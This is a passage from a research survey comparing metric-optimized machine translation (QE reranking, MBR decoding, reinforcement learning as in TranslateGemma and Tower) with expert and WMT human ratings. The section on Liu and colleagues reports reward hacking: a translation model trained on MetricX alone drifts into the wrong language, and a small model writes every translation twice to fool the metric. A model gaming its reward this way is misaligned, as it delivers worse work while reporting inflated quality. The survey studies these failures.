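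The experts also scored QE reranking better than beam search, unlike in the earlier tests with COMET-QE. This time the reranking used a newer metric, MetricX-XXL-QE, and the candidates came from epsilon sampling, which made them cleaner than the raw samples used in 2021. Either change could explain the different result.

MetricX-XXL shares its architecture and training ratings with the QE metric used to select the translations. It gave the reranked output the highest score of the five systems, above even the WMT 2022 winner, but the experts ranked it fourth. COMET20 ranked all five systems in the same order as the experts but was less reliable about the size of the differences. Self-training raised COMET20 by only 0.16 points, which was not significant, and switching to the stronger PaLM-2 teacher added another 1.24. In the expert ratings, self-training brought the larger improvement, 0.084,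 and the new teacher added only 0.014.

MetricX-XXL overrated the reranked output much more than the fine-tuned models. One likely reason is that a reranker picks the translation with the best metric score for each sentence, which favors translations the metric overrates by accident. A fine-tuned model mostly learns what its 200,000 selected training translations have in common, so accidental errors should partly cancel out. The model could still learn the metric's consistent errors, such as a preference for short translations, because they would remain in the training data.

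Automatic scores are consistent with this explanation. Finkelstein and colleagues fine-tuned student models on data selected from pools of 32, 64, 128 and 256 candidates, and every student had a higher COMET20 score than its teacher's reranked output. But experts did not rate these students' translations, and the researchers did not test the explanation directly.

Using the same metric repeatedly was less successful. A second round of QE fine-tuning lowered COMET20 from 59.63 to 58.06, removing most of the first round's gain. On a model already fine-tuned on BLEURT-selected translations, MBR decoding with BLEURT lowered COMET20 from 58.02 with beam search to 55.21, while QE reranking raised it to 60.03. Finkelstein and colleagues concluded that using one metric both to create the training data and to select the final output causes overfitting.

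### Comparisons that the experts did not make

The experts rated five systems, none of which had been fine-tuned on translations selected by MBR decoding. A system fine-tuned on PaLM-2 translations that were selected this way, with BLEURT as the metric, had the highest COMET20 score, 63.62, compared with 63.26 for the WMT 2022 winner. COMET20 may not be a reliable measure of MBR-fine-tuned systems because its developers trained it on the same human ratings as BLEURT, and the researchers warned that it might favor these systems.

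The evidence that metric-selected translations can be better training material than human ones also comes from automatic metrics. The base model scored 62.34 on COMET20 after fine-tuning on PaLM-2 translations selected by QE reranking, compared with 60.95 after fine-tuning on human translations. For English to Japanese, the gap was almost ten points, but the researchers had only 1,000 human translations for that pair, against 200,000 from PaLM-2. Both QE-fine-tuned systems in the MQM study had already learned from human translations, so the experts confirmed that metric-selected data can add to human data but did not test whether it can replace it.

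A stronger teacher could also help without any metric. Fine-tuning the student on PaLM-2's greedy output raised COMET20 by 0.66 points over the model trained on human translations, compared with 1.40 points when QE reranking selected PaLM-2's output. By this measure, nearly half of the gain came from the teacher alone. In the equivalent control for self-training, fine-tuning the model on its own beam search output lowered COMET20 by 0.89 points. This supports the claim that selection by a metric was essential for self-training, though this result also lacks expert ratings.

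### Labeling the training data by quality

Tomani, Vilar and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Aware Translation Models*, kept all 296 million English-to-German training pairs and used the metric MetricX-QE to label them. They sorted the pairs by score into ten groups of equal size, numbered from 0 (worst) to 9 (best). They then trained two kinds of model with 551 million parameters.

The first method, quality prompting, attaches the group number to the source sentence. The model learns what translations of each quality look like, and users attach a 9 to request the best. The labels had a strong effect. For example, when the source was "Needless to say, it was chaos", the model produced a German sentence meaning "It was a very nice day" with the label 0 and a nearly perfect translation with the label 9.

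The second method, quality prediction, puts the number after the translation instead, so the model learns to grade its own output. To translate a sentence, the researchers sampled 1,024 translations and kept the one with the best predicted grade, breaking ties by the model's confidence in that grade.

Human raters evaluated the output on the WMT 2022 test set using MQM, with the same guidelines as the earlier Google studies. The paper does not give the number of raters. The baseline was an identical model trained without labels. MBR decoding used BLEURT with 50 candidates.

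| Output | MetricX | COMET22 | BLEU | MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80.2 | 85.8 | 35.4 | 1.81 |
| Quality prompting | 82.3 | 87.1 | 36.6 | 1.43† |
| Quality prediction | 82.0 | 86.5 | 27.1 | 2.07 |
| Baseline model, reranked with MetricX-QE | 83.3 | 86.9 | 28.1 | 1.50† |
| Baseline model, MBR decoding | 82.5 | 86.8 | 30.8 | 1.41† |
| Quality prompting and MBR decoding | **83.5** | 87.4 | 31.9 | **1.36**† |
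| Quality prediction and MBR decoding | 83.4 | **87.5** | 31.1 | 1.45† |

† Significantly better than the baseline (p < 0.05).

Quality prompting reduced the error points experts assigned by 21%, slightly more than reranking 1,024 candidates with MetricX-QE, and needed only a single pass through the model. In this case, every automatic metric, including BLEU, also improved.

With quality prediction, MetricX rose by 1.8 points and COMET22 by 0.7, a significant increase, but the experts scored the output 14% worse than the baseline. The paper does not mark that decline as significant. BLEU fell sharply, but it fell almost as far for QE reranking, which the experts found significantly better than the baseline, so a drop in BLEU did not reliably indicate worse translations.

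The poor result for quality prediction was probably due to weak grading. On WMT's 2023 English-to-German data, MetricX-QE's scores for individual segments had a correlation of 0.626 with human scores, compared with only 0.412 for the model's own grades. When a weaker metric is used to pick the top candidate out of 1,024, the pick is more likely to be one the metric overrated. When Tomani and colleagues used the grades only to narrow the pool to 50 candidates and let MBR decoding choose among them, the MQM score improved from 2.07 to 1.45. But MBR decoding without the grades scored 1.41 on the baseline model's samples, so the grades added nothing to it. The paper describes both combinations as significant improvements over ordinary MBR decoding, but its table supports this only for quality prompting.

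Errors in the metric can do less harm in quality prompting than in quality prediction, where one undeserved high grade is enough to ruin a translation. Quality prompting uses the metric to divide existing training pairs into broad groups. The best group still contains almost 30 million pairs, so a few thousand bad ones with undeserved high scores would have little influence on what the model learns from it.

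Much of the benefit of the labels may come from separating good training data from bad. When the researchers discarded the half of the training data with the lowest MetricX-QE scores, an ordinary model's COMET22 score rose from 85.8 to 87.0, almost as high as with quality prompting. Adding labels to the filtered data raised the score only to 87.3. Raters did not assess the models trained on filtered data, so it is unclear whether quality prompting would have kept its advantage under MQM.

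### Reinforcement learning with a single metric

Reinforcement learning optimizes a metric more strongly, because the model keeps producing new translations in response to the scores. Early studies reported encouraging human ratings, though not from MQM. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) used BLEURT as the reward and paid crowd workers to compare translations from German, Russian and Japanese into English. Three workers judged each of 50 tasks for each language and pair of models. Models trained with BLEURT left out less of the source's meaning, but adequacy improved unevenly, and BLEU scores fell. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023) alternated between sampling translations and training on those with high reward scores. Human raters judged the resulting model's translations better than those of a model trained only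 on example translations.

More recent work shows that a single QE reward can fail badly. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used MetricX as a QE metric to train LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open model that covers more than 100 languages. They wanted to improve languages with few human translations, so they used only source texts. The model answered in the wrong language in 7.67% of cases before training, and in 92.43% after training with MetricX as the only reward.

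The training method explains how a rare error could take over. For each source sentence the model samples eight translations, and the method compares each reward $r_k$ with the average of the group:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

The result is called the advantage. Training makes translations with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose seven translations are in the right language and MetricX gives each of them −6, where 0 is perfect, while the eighth is fluent but in the wrong language and gets −2. The eighth has an advantage of about 2.6 and the others have −0.4, so the update makes output in the wrong language more probable. Such output then appears in more groups and receives more rewards. If 7.67% of all samples were in the wrong language, and the errors were spread evenly, nearly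 half of the groups would contain at least one such sample at the start.

MetricX could not prevent this because it does not check which language the translation is in. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the related metric XCOMET gave 97.9 out of 100 to Korean output for an English sentence that should have been translated into Chinese. They also found that a QE metric can give a perfect score to output that just repeats the source.

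After training, a small model with 500 million parameters exploited a weakness in MetricX by writing every translation twice. MetricX can score translations with or without a reference, and it apparently treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. The larger models in the study did not do this.

The researchers' fix, WALAR, adds two checks. Output in the wrong language gets −25, the worst possible MetricX score. All other output gets its MetricX score plus a bonus of up to 20 points for word alignment, which measures how many words in the source and the translation have a counterpart in the other. Copied text, omissions and additions are therefore rewarded less. With both checks, 4.44% of output was in the wrong language. Translations averaged 65 tokens, close to the references' 62. The original model averaged 83 tokens, and the model trained on MetricX alone averaged 40.

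Human annotators then compared translations from the original model and the WALAR version, shown in random order. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the WALAR version in 42% of cases and the original in 24%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. They rated the rest as equal. These preferences support the claim that the repaired reward improved the translations, at least in two pairs where the original model had much room to improve. However, the annotators did not mark errors, so the results do not show whether some kinds of error increased.

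Raising the maximum word alignment bonus from 0 to 20 points improved spBLEU, a version of BLEU for many languages, from 12.88 to 19.71, but worsened the MetricX score from −4.38 to −5.27. Liu and colleagues trusted spBLEU because their training directly optimized a neural metric. That was a reasonable precaution, but they did not ask people to compare models with different bonuses.

### TranslateGemma and its five rewards

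There appear to be few MQM studies of reward-trained translators from 2025 and 2026. Some systems have other kinds of human ratings. For example, *Seed-X* (Cheng et al., 2025) describes an open translation model with 7 billion parameters, released with a public challenge set and human evaluations. Reward-trained systems also appear in WMT's annual human rankings. The most detailed MQM comparison is in the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026).

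TranslateGemma is a set of open translation models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, based on the Gemma 3 models of the same sizes. Google trained each in two stages, first by supervised fine-tuning on example translations and then by reinforcement learning. The second stage used five rewards:

| Reward | What it measures | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24-XXL-QE | Predicted MQM score, from the source and the translation | Whole translation |
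| AutoMQM | Errors marked by a version of Gemma 3 27B that Google had fine-tuned on WMT's MQM ratings from 2020 to 2023 | Individual words |
| chrF | Overlap with a reference translation written by Google's Gemini model | Whole translation |
| Naturalness rater | Wording that a native speaker would not use, marked by the model that reinforcement learning started from | Individual words |
| General reward model | Reasoning, following instructions and multilingual ability | Whole response |

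The variety of rewards should make it harder to earn a high total by exploiting one metric, for the same reason that ensembles helped with selection. The chrF reward may be particularly useful against the failures that Liu and colleagues found, because a copied source or a translation in the wrong language has little overlap with the reference. But the technical report includes no separate tests of the rewards, so the contribution of each is unknown. The rewards are also not fully independent, because MetricX and AutoMQM were both trained on WMT ratings, and MetricX was used to select the references for chrF.

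### How the rewards combine

A score for a whole translation does not identify the words that earned or lost it. If a translation has one bad word in twenty, a low score makes all twenty less probable. AutoMQM and the naturalness rater mark specific spans, so their signals can apply to the relevant words alone. Google added the two kinds of signal for each token $t$ and then normalized the sums across the batch of training examples:

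$$A_t = A^{\text{whole}} + A^{\text{span}}_t, \qquad \hat{A}_t = \frac{A_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $A^{\text{whole}}$ is the same for every token in a translation, $A^{\text{span}}_t$ reflects the errors marked on token $t$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the batch.

In the shop example from the Gemini study, a translation wrongly claimed that an item was not in stock. The numbers here are invented to show how the update works. If MetricX gives the translation a high score, adding 1.5 points to every token, and AutoMQM marks "stock" as a major error worth −5, then "stock" totals −3.5 and the other tokens keep their 1.5. With a batch mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the normalized values are −1.75 and 0.75, so the update makes "stock" less probable and the other tokens more probable. The correction works only if AutoMQM detects the error.

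### What the experts found

Professional translators used MQM, in which lower scores are better, to rate translations by TranslateGemma 27B, TranslateGemma 12B and the original Gemma 3 27B. The source texts were news, literature and social media posts from WMT 2025. The raters saw passages of up to 12 source sentences, and the same person rated all three translations of each document.

| Language pair | TranslateGemma 27B | TranslateGemma 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
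|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | **1.8** | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| English to German | 2.3 | 3.2 | **2.2** |
| English to Marathi | **3.1** | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| English to Korean | **3.1** | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| English to Swahili | **4.2** | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | **5.3** | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| English to Chinese | **6.3** | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| English to Serbian | **8.7** | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Czech to German | 10.3 | 11.4 | **10.2** |
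| Japanese to English | 13.4 | 15.7 | **11.6** |

The 27B model had 15% to 34% fewer error points than Gemma 3 27B in seven language pairs. The largest proportional gain was in Marathi, where the score fell from 4.7 to 3.1. The report gives no significance tests, but seven improvements of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. In the Gemini selection study, by contrast, choosing translations by a single metric brought no significant improvement in any pair.

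The models were about level in the two pairs with German as the target language. A lack of room for improvement could explain this for English to German, where Gemma 3 had its best score, but not for Czech to German, where it scored 10.2. A lack of German coverage in the rewards doesn't explain it either, because WMT's MQM ratings had included English to German from the start.

From Japanese to English, TranslateGemma 27B was clearly worse, at 13.4 against 11.6. The researchers traced the decline to mistranslated names and found that other types of error had decreased. They do not explain why more names were mistranslated. One possibility is that the rewards did not reliably penalize wrong names. The characters of a Japanese name often allow several readings, and a QE metric that uses only the source and the translation may give any plausible reading a good score. MQM raters can mark a wrong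 name as a major error, so a few wrong names can outweigh many small improvements in style.

### Where the metrics were wrong

The report's automatic scores come from a different test set, WMT24++, which covers 55 language pairs. MetricX improved in all 55. The average scores were:

| Model | MetricX (lower is better) | COMET22 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma 27B | **3.09** | **84.4** |
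| TranslateGemma 12B | 3.60 | 83.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.04 | 83.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.86 | 81.6 |

The report also lists MetricX scores for individual language pairs, two of which the experts rated. For English to Swahili, the two measures agree reasonably well: MetricX improved from 5.92 to 4.45, and the 27B model's MQM score improved from 5.2 to 4.2. For English to German, MetricX improved by a larger proportion, 27% (from 1.63 to 1.19), but the MQM score worsened slightly, from 2.2 to 2.3. The list does not give the model size, though the MetricX scores are presumably for the 27B model. Because the test sets differ, TranslateGemma could in principle have improved on the WMT24++ texts and not on those from WMT 2025. However, if the drop of more than a quarter in predicted errors reflected a real improvement, it should have had some effect on the human ratings.

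The expert ratings of the 12B model also contradicted its metric scores. The report concluded that the model surpasses Gemma 3 27B because its average MetricX score was 11% better and its COMET22 score was also higher. The experts scored it worse than Gemma 3 27B in seven of ten language pairs, better in two and equal in one. It had 52% more error points from English to Serbian and 45% more from English to German. In discussing the human ratings, the report calls the 12B model still competitive, especially for widely used languages, which is generous given the expert scores for German and Chinese.

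Differences in language and text could explain part of this disagreement, since the automatic averages include many language pairs that the experts did not rate. But the non-English sources are not the cause, because the experts also scored the 12B model worse in four of the seven pairs that translate from English.

The metrics did better when comparing the two TranslateGemma models with each other. They scored the 27B version higher, and the experts agreed in all ten pairs. Both models were trained on the same rewards, so MetricX probably inflated their scores by similar amounts, and the difference between the scores still reflected quality. Gemma 3 did not have that training, and when only one of two models has been optimized for a metric, the inflation in its score counts as an advantage.

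The experts' ratings contradict only the claim that training made up for the difference in size. Judging whether training made the 12B model better or worse would require a comparison with Gemma 3 12B, which the experts did not rate. TranslateGemma may have improved on it, as the metrics indicate.

COMET22 was not one of the rewards, but its scores rose and did not reveal the problem. A related metric can share the errors of the reward metrics, as the selection experiments had already shown. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* nevertheless treats the increase as a sign that the improvement carries over to metrics that the training did not optimize.

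### How much did reinforcement learning contribute?

The MQM comparison cannot show whether the gains held, because TranslateGemma is Gemma 3 after two further stages of training, and the experts did not rate the model between them. The supervised stage alone could have improved the translations considerably. It used human translations for many less common languages, along with translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash, probably a stronger model than Gemma 3. The PaLM-2 experiment suggested that learning from a better translator can help even without a metric.

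The supervised stage also optimized a metric. To choose source texts, the team had Gemini translate each candidate twice, once by greedy decoding and once by sampling, and kept the texts where the sampled translation improved most on the greedy one according to MetricX-24-QE. Gemini then produced 128 translations of each chosen text, and the team kept the one that scored best on the same metric. This is QE fine-tuning with a stronger teacher, similar to what Finkelstein and colleagues had done.

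Choosing the source texts with the largest gaps between the MetricX scores of the sample and the greedy version may have increased metric bias. A large gap can mean that the sample was better, but it can also mean that MetricX overrated the sample or underrated the greedy version, and this selection favors all three cases. The team expected these texts to benefit most from selection among 128 candidates, but the report does not check that with human ratings.

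Versions of MetricX-24 helped to choose the source texts, chose the translations, supplied a reward and produced the headline scores. The team didn't publish expert ratings of the model after supervised fine-tuning alone, which would show what reinforcement learning added. Nor did it publish expert ratings of a model fine-tuned on Gemini's greedy translations of randomly chosen texts, which would isolate the effect of metric selection. The improvement in seven language pairs is therefore evidence for the whole training recipe, not for its rewards in particular.

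## What did the annual WMT evaluations show about metric-optimized systems?

Metric-optimized systems did well in WMT's human evaluations, but often not as well as the automatic metrics suggested. The clearest case is the largest Tower-v2 model, which used MBR decoding, in 2024. Automatic metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but by average human score it was the best machine system in only one pair, although it was in the top three in seven (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

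Most of the expert studies described so far were each run by a single company or research group that chose which model and metrics to test. At WMT, dozens of teams translate the same new texts, and raters score all the selected systems in a language pair under the same protocol. The organizers also publish automatic scores for those systems, so readers can compare their automatic and human ranks. However, the systems differ in many ways besides whether they were optimized for a metric, so we can't tell from their ranks how much that optimization helped or harmed the translations.

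### MBR decoding in the WMT22 metrics task

WMT also runs a competition for metrics that tests how closely each metric's scores match human ratings. In *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) added outputs from MBR decoding and reranking to the translations the metrics had to score. They wanted some translations to differ from the usual entries, and they expected those translations to be harder for metrics to score.

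The MBR outputs came from one "transformer-big" model trained only on WMT's bilingual data. The organizers avoided a stronger model, hoping to see new kinds of error. They drew 256 samples per sentence directly from the model's distribution and selected translations with BLEU, BLEURT-20 or COMET-20. Professional translators rated the outputs using MQM with the usual weights. In this table, lower scores are better and the places count only machine systems.

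| Output | English to German | English to Russian | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best machine system | 0.79 | 1.37 | 2.47 |
| MBR with BLEU | 0.96 (2nd of 14) | 1.85 (2nd of 15) | 3.00 (8th of 14) |
| MBR with COMET-20 | 1.08 (5th) | 2.10 (6th) | 2.87 (6th) |
| MBR with BLEURT-20 | 1.11 (6th) | – | 2.51 (2nd) |

These are good results for a model that the organizers had not chosen for its strength. But the raters did not score its beam search output, so the table doesn't show whether MBR decoding improved the translations.

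The three outputs came from the same model, so they allow a comparison of utility metrics. BLEU did better than COMET-20 for German and Russian, and worse for Chinese to English. The German result conflicts with the first MBR experiment, in which experts clearly preferred BLEURT to BLEU. BLEU also did better on German news alone (1.29, compared with 1.55 for BLEURT-20), so the wider range of texts in 2022 can't explain the conflict. A more likely reason is the quality of the samples. MBR decoding with BLEU stays close to the model's most probable wording, so it should be less exposed to bad samples, which the earlier weak-model test had shown can do a lot of harm with BLEURT. The differences are also small. For German, the gap between BLEU and BLEURT-20 equals one minor error in about seven segments, and the paper reports no significance tests for it.

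A method can improve a model's translations and still finish near the bottom at WMT, because newer models do better without it. For German and Russian, the organizers applied the tuned reranker developed by Fernandes and colleagues to 200 candidates from models built for WMT's 2019 competition. The results table does not label this output, but it is probably the system called QUARTZ, which came 10th of 14 for German and 14th of 15 for Russian. In the earlier MQM study, the same reranker had scored higher than beam search with models from the 2019 competition, significantly so for Russian.

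Across the three language pairs, BLEURT-20 and COMET-20 ranked 84.7% and 83.6% of system pairs in the same order as the experts, compared with 86.5% for the best metric and 70.8% for BLEU. Both utility metrics therefore remained useful for ranking systems in general. However, the paper does not list each metric's score for each system, so it doesn't directly show whether the metrics overrated the optimized outputs.

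These percentages would barely reflect a metric's bias toward translations selected with it. The 14 German systems form 91 pairs, and only five of those would have been reversed if BLEURT-20 had wrongly moved the output selected with it from sixth place to first. For German, BLEURT-20's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' scores, well below the best metric's 0.91, and overrating that output could have contributed to the gap. But UniTE, another neural metric, had a correlation of only 0.64, even though the organizers had not used it to select any translations.

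### Tower's automatic and human ranks at WMT24

WMT24 received 105 main entries, too many for people to rate. The organizers therefore used an automatic ranking, AutoRank, to choose 10 to 15 systems per language pair for human evaluation. AutoRank combines a reference-based metric, MetricX-23-XL, with a QE metric, CometKiwi-DA-XL. It rescales each metric's scores so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets N, where N is the number of systems, then averages the two. The organizers chose metrics built on different language models to reduce bias.

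Unbabel entered the 70-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2, using MBR decoding with COMET as the utility metric. The system's AutoRank was 1.0, the best possible, in every language pair. The next table compares its human score with that of the best other machine system. ESA scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. For the two language pairs scored with MQM, lower is better, and the table omits the minus signs that WMT prints.

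| Language pair | Ratings | Tower | Best other system | That system's AutoRank | Tower's place by human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to Ukrainian | ESA | 92.2 | 93.0 (Claude 3.5) | 1.7 | 3rd of 11 |
| English to Chinese | ESA | 89.6 | 89.6 (GPT-4) | 2.0 | 2nd of 12 |
| English to Czech | ESA | 91.6 | 91.2 (Claude 3.5) | 2.1 | 1st of 15 |
| English to Hindi | ESA | 90.5 | 91.3 (TranssionMT) | 1.3 | 2nd of 10 |
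| English to Icelandic | ESA | 80.2 | 84.3 (Dubformer) | 2.5 | 3rd of 10 |
| English to Japanese | ESA | 89.7 | 91.1 (Online-B) | 1.4 | 6th of 12 |
| English to Russian | ESA | 88.1 | 89.1 (Dubformer) | 1.9 | 3rd of 13 |
| English to Spanish | ESA | 88.9 | 93.4 (Dubformer) | 2.0 | 5th of 13 |
| English to Ukrainian | ESA | 89.8 | 90.5 (Claude 3.5) | 2.0 | 2nd of 10 |
| English to German | MQM | 1.9 | 1.6 (GPT-4) | 1.8 | 5th of 17 |
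| Japanese to Chinese | MQM | 1.9 | 1.4 (Claude 3.5) | 1.7 | 4th of 14 |

The places exclude human translations and follow WMT's order where rounded scores are equal.

The metrics ranked Tower first in every language pair. Human evaluators also rated it highly, but not always first. In six of the nine ESA pairs, it scored higher than the best other system or at most one point lower. It was furthest behind in Spanish and Icelandic, where it trailed by more than four points.

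Kocmi and colleagues credit Tower with winning eight language pairs, counting every system in the top statistical group as a winner. For Japanese, Tower was in that group even though its official rank means that six other translations, one of them human, were significantly better.

The organizers attribute the mismatch to metric bias from MBR decoding. Their summary suggests that AutoRank used COMET, which was Tower's utility metric, but their description of AutoRank lists MetricX and CometKiwi instead. The case is therefore further evidence for the Gemini study's finding that metrics related to the utility metric can share its bias.

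The WMT organizers warned that systems optimized with COMET or MetricX would get artificially high scores. They treated the human ranking as final and did not adjust the automatic scores to correct for this bias.

### Other WMT24 systems

MBR decoding did not always produce a mismatch between metric and human rankings. Huawei's translation team, HW-TSC, used it to choose between translations from a dedicated translation model and a language model. Its English-to-Chinese system ranked eighth of 12 by AutoRank and ninth by human score (86.2).

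The gap was wider for CUNI-GA, a Charles University system for English to Czech. It ranked fourth of 15 by AutoRank, but its human score of 82.1 was only 12th. CUNI-DocTransformer, from the same university, had a much worse AutoRank (4.4, compared with 2.3 for CUNI-GA) but a better human score (84.3).

Optimization could explain the gap if "GA" stands for genetic algorithm, a method that can recombine candidate translations to raise a metric's score. CUNI-GA also translated one sentence at a time, which could have lowered its human ratings, since raters saw whole documents. But that is unlikely to be the full explanation, because CUNI-MH, another of the university's systems, also translated single sentences and came fourth with the raters.

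### Why a rank cannot isolate the effect of MBR decoding

Unbabel had trained Tower specifically for translation. The organizers prompted GPT-4, Claude and other general-purpose models with the same three example translations. Some teams trained small models from scratch on a fixed list of data, and others fine-tuned existing language models. Any of these differences could outweigh the effect of the decoding method.

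Tower placed fifth for German and first for Czech, but neither result shows whether MBR decoding helped or harmed its translations, because the raters never saw its greedy output. For German, that output might have come third or tenth.

The gap between automatic and human ranks is better evidence because it reflects how metrics scored the system, regardless of what made its translations good or bad. But MBR decoding may not be the only cause of the gap. Unbabel had also used metrics to filter Tower's training data, so the model could already have learned to produce translations that those metrics score highly.

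### Separating the effects of filtering and MBR decoding

Pombal and colleagues tested both possible causes: direct interference, where a metric is used to choose the output, and indirect interference, where it influences the model through training data or tuning.

For the indirect case, they trained four versions of Gemma 2B, a small language model, each on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. One version used a random sample, and the others used the examples that scored highest on CometKiwi, MetricX-QE or XCOMET-QE. For the direct case, they compared Tower's greedy output with its output from MBR decoding, as described earlier. The table shows one English-to-Chinese example of each case.

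| Comparison | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, random data → CometKiwi-filtered data | 76.78 → 79.28 | 59.71 → 62.73 | 24.36 → 26.57 | 21.70 → 26.16 |
| Tower 7B, greedy → MBR with COMET | 87.22 → 88.38 | 72.89 → 72.55 | 43.23 → 39.75 | 44.46 → 40.21 |

CometKiwi filtering raised all four scores, whereas MBR decoding raised COMET and lowered the other three. Filtering also showed some bias, since each metric's best score went to the model trained on data selected by that metric or a closely related version. But the metrics mostly showed an improvement from filtering, and the paper concludes that interference was stronger with MBR decoding. This fits the earlier finding that a metric overrated reranked output more than output from models fine-tuned on its selections. No human raters scored the translations in either experiment, so the size of the real improvements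 is unknown.

Such inflation could easily mislead a developer. According to earlier research cited in the paper, people normally prefer the better-scoring system more than 90% of the time when its COMET score is more than one point higher. The paper warns that this figure is probably too high for a system optimized with COMET.

BLEURT would have been an unreliable check, because MBR decoding with COMET raised both BLEURT and COMET scores in three of the four language directions tested. BLEURT fell only for English to Chinese. For English to German, it rose from 71.87 to 72.86 while chrF fell from 68.19 to 66.94.

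### The check against human scores

To show that COMET overrated Tower's translations relative to human scores, Pombal and colleagues used WMT24's English-to-Chinese ESA ratings.

The researchers needed a strong system that had not used COMET, and chose GPT-4, which the raters had ranked first. For each segment, they subtracted the scores of four other systems that had not used COMET (IOL-Research, IKUN, IKUN-C and Llama 3 70B) from GPT-4's score, once with COMET and once with the human ratings. They then did the same for Tower.

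COMET favored Tower over GPT-4. For a given lead in the human scores, Tower's lead in COMET was larger than GPT-4's. The overall ranking for this language pair is consistent with this. Both systems had an average human score of 89.6, but Tower had the better AutoRank, 1.0 to GPT-4's 2.0.

This test is more informative than comparing ranks because it takes Tower's human scores into account. But it compares only two systems, and COMET might also have overrated Tower's greedy translations. Ruling that out would require human ratings of the greedy output.

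### A correction for the inflated scores

The correction that Pombal and colleagues proposed, called MintAdjust, has three steps:

1. Score Tower's greedy translations with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX.
2. Train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four.
3. For every translation in the comparison, replace the actual COMET score with the model's prediction.

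For example, suppose Tower's MBR translation has a COMET score of 90, but greedy translations with similar scores on the other four metrics usually get 88. MintAdjust would give it about 88.

Pombal and colleagues evaluated the correction with soft pairwise accuracy, which measures whether a metric prefers the same systems as the raters and is about as confident. For two systems $i$ and $j$, let $p^h_{ij}$ be the p-value for the hypothesis that humans prefer $i$, and $p^m_{ij}$ the equivalent for the metric. The metric's score for that pair is:

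$$1 - \left| p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij} \right|$$

The final accuracy is the average over pairs. If the two p-values for a pair were 0.95 and 0.05, the metric would score only 0.10 on that pair, because the p-values strongly favor opposite results.

The correction did no better than COMET overall (both scored 0.828) and only slightly better in comparisons between Tower and the strongest systems (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). About 60% of that gain came from Japanese to Chinese, and the correction made no difference in six of the 11 language pairs.

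The Icelandic results show why the correction achieved so little. The raters ranked Tower above GPT-4 but below Claude. COMET, the other three neural metrics and the correction all had an accuracy of 0.5015, which is what a metric would get if it confidently ranked Tower above both. The neural metrics also had identical accuracies in seven other language pairs, so they probably made the same confident judgments there.

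The overlap-based metric chrF did not share this bias and scored 0.9985 for Icelandic, which means it agreed with the raters on both systems. But it scored only 0.0193 for English to Czech, where the raters ranked Tower above all three competitors. It seems to have underrated Tower about as consistently as the neural metrics overrated it. None of the metrics reliably distinguished the cases where Tower was better from those where it was not, and MintAdjust used only their scores as input.

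Other versions did better. The best, which used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems' translations, scored 0.8656 over all the pairs that included Tower. But the researchers tried 18 versions on the same 11 language pairs, so some of that advantage could be luck. A simple average of the same metrics' rescaled segment scores reached 0.8457, so nearly half of the improvement over COMET did not require the learned correction.

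### Changes at WMT25 and WMT26

The organizers relied on human ratings again in 2025, but Kocmi and colleagues report in the WMT25 findings that the human evaluation covered only 15 of the 30 language pairs, 13 of them with ESA. The other 15 pairs had no human ranking to correct any advantage that automatic metrics gave to optimized systems.

The promise to have people evaluate nearly every system at WMT26 addressed another possible effect of metric bias. In 2024, AutoRank had also determined which systems people would rate. A proprietary system had to be in the top third to qualify, so an optimized system with inflated scores could have displaced a better one. WMT planned to make the larger evaluation affordable by dynamically sampling the translations to be rated. The findings have since appeared with the subtitle "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale", according to the reference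 list of *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models.

Some teams have begun to optimize for a language model's judgment instead of a conventional metric. Wu and colleagues entered all 23 translation directions at WMT26 with the pairwise comparison method described earlier. A language model produces the candidates by repeatedly refining its translation instead of drawing independent samples. A language model used as a judge can also overrate the translations it selects, as the experiments with Prometheus 2 and InstructScore suggested.

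References could also introduce bias. WMT said that any references for the WMT26 task on automatic quality scoring would be machine translations either edited by people or selected and reviewed by an automatic process. If that process uses a metric, systems optimized for a similar metric could produce translations closer to the references and gain an extra advantage in reference-based scores.

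## How do metric-optimized translations compare with human references?

Human references had fewer errors than metric-optimized translations in most expert studies of older translation models. The optimized translations had fewer errors in only a few cases, where the reference was probably poor. Translations by large language models have since scored better than references in several expert evaluations. Often these translations weren't optimized for a metric, so metric optimization can't be the main reason.

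### Older translation models

In three of the earlier studies, experts marked errors in a human translation of the news as well as in the machine outputs. The last column of this table shows the share of the gap between beam search and the human translation that the best optimized output closed.

| Study | Direction | Beam search | Best optimized output | Human reference | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
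| Freitag and colleagues, first MBR experiment | English to German | 2.030 | 1.571 | **0.388** | 28% |
| | German to English | 0.345 | **0.272** | 0.447 | – |
| Freitag and colleagues, 2023 sampling study | English to German | 1.36 | 1.04 | **0.55** | 40% |
| | English to Chinese | 4.77 | 3.61 | **1.86** | 40% |
| | Chinese to English | 3.61 | 3.02 | **1.53** | 28% |
| | German to English | 1.43 | **1.07** | 1.26 | – |
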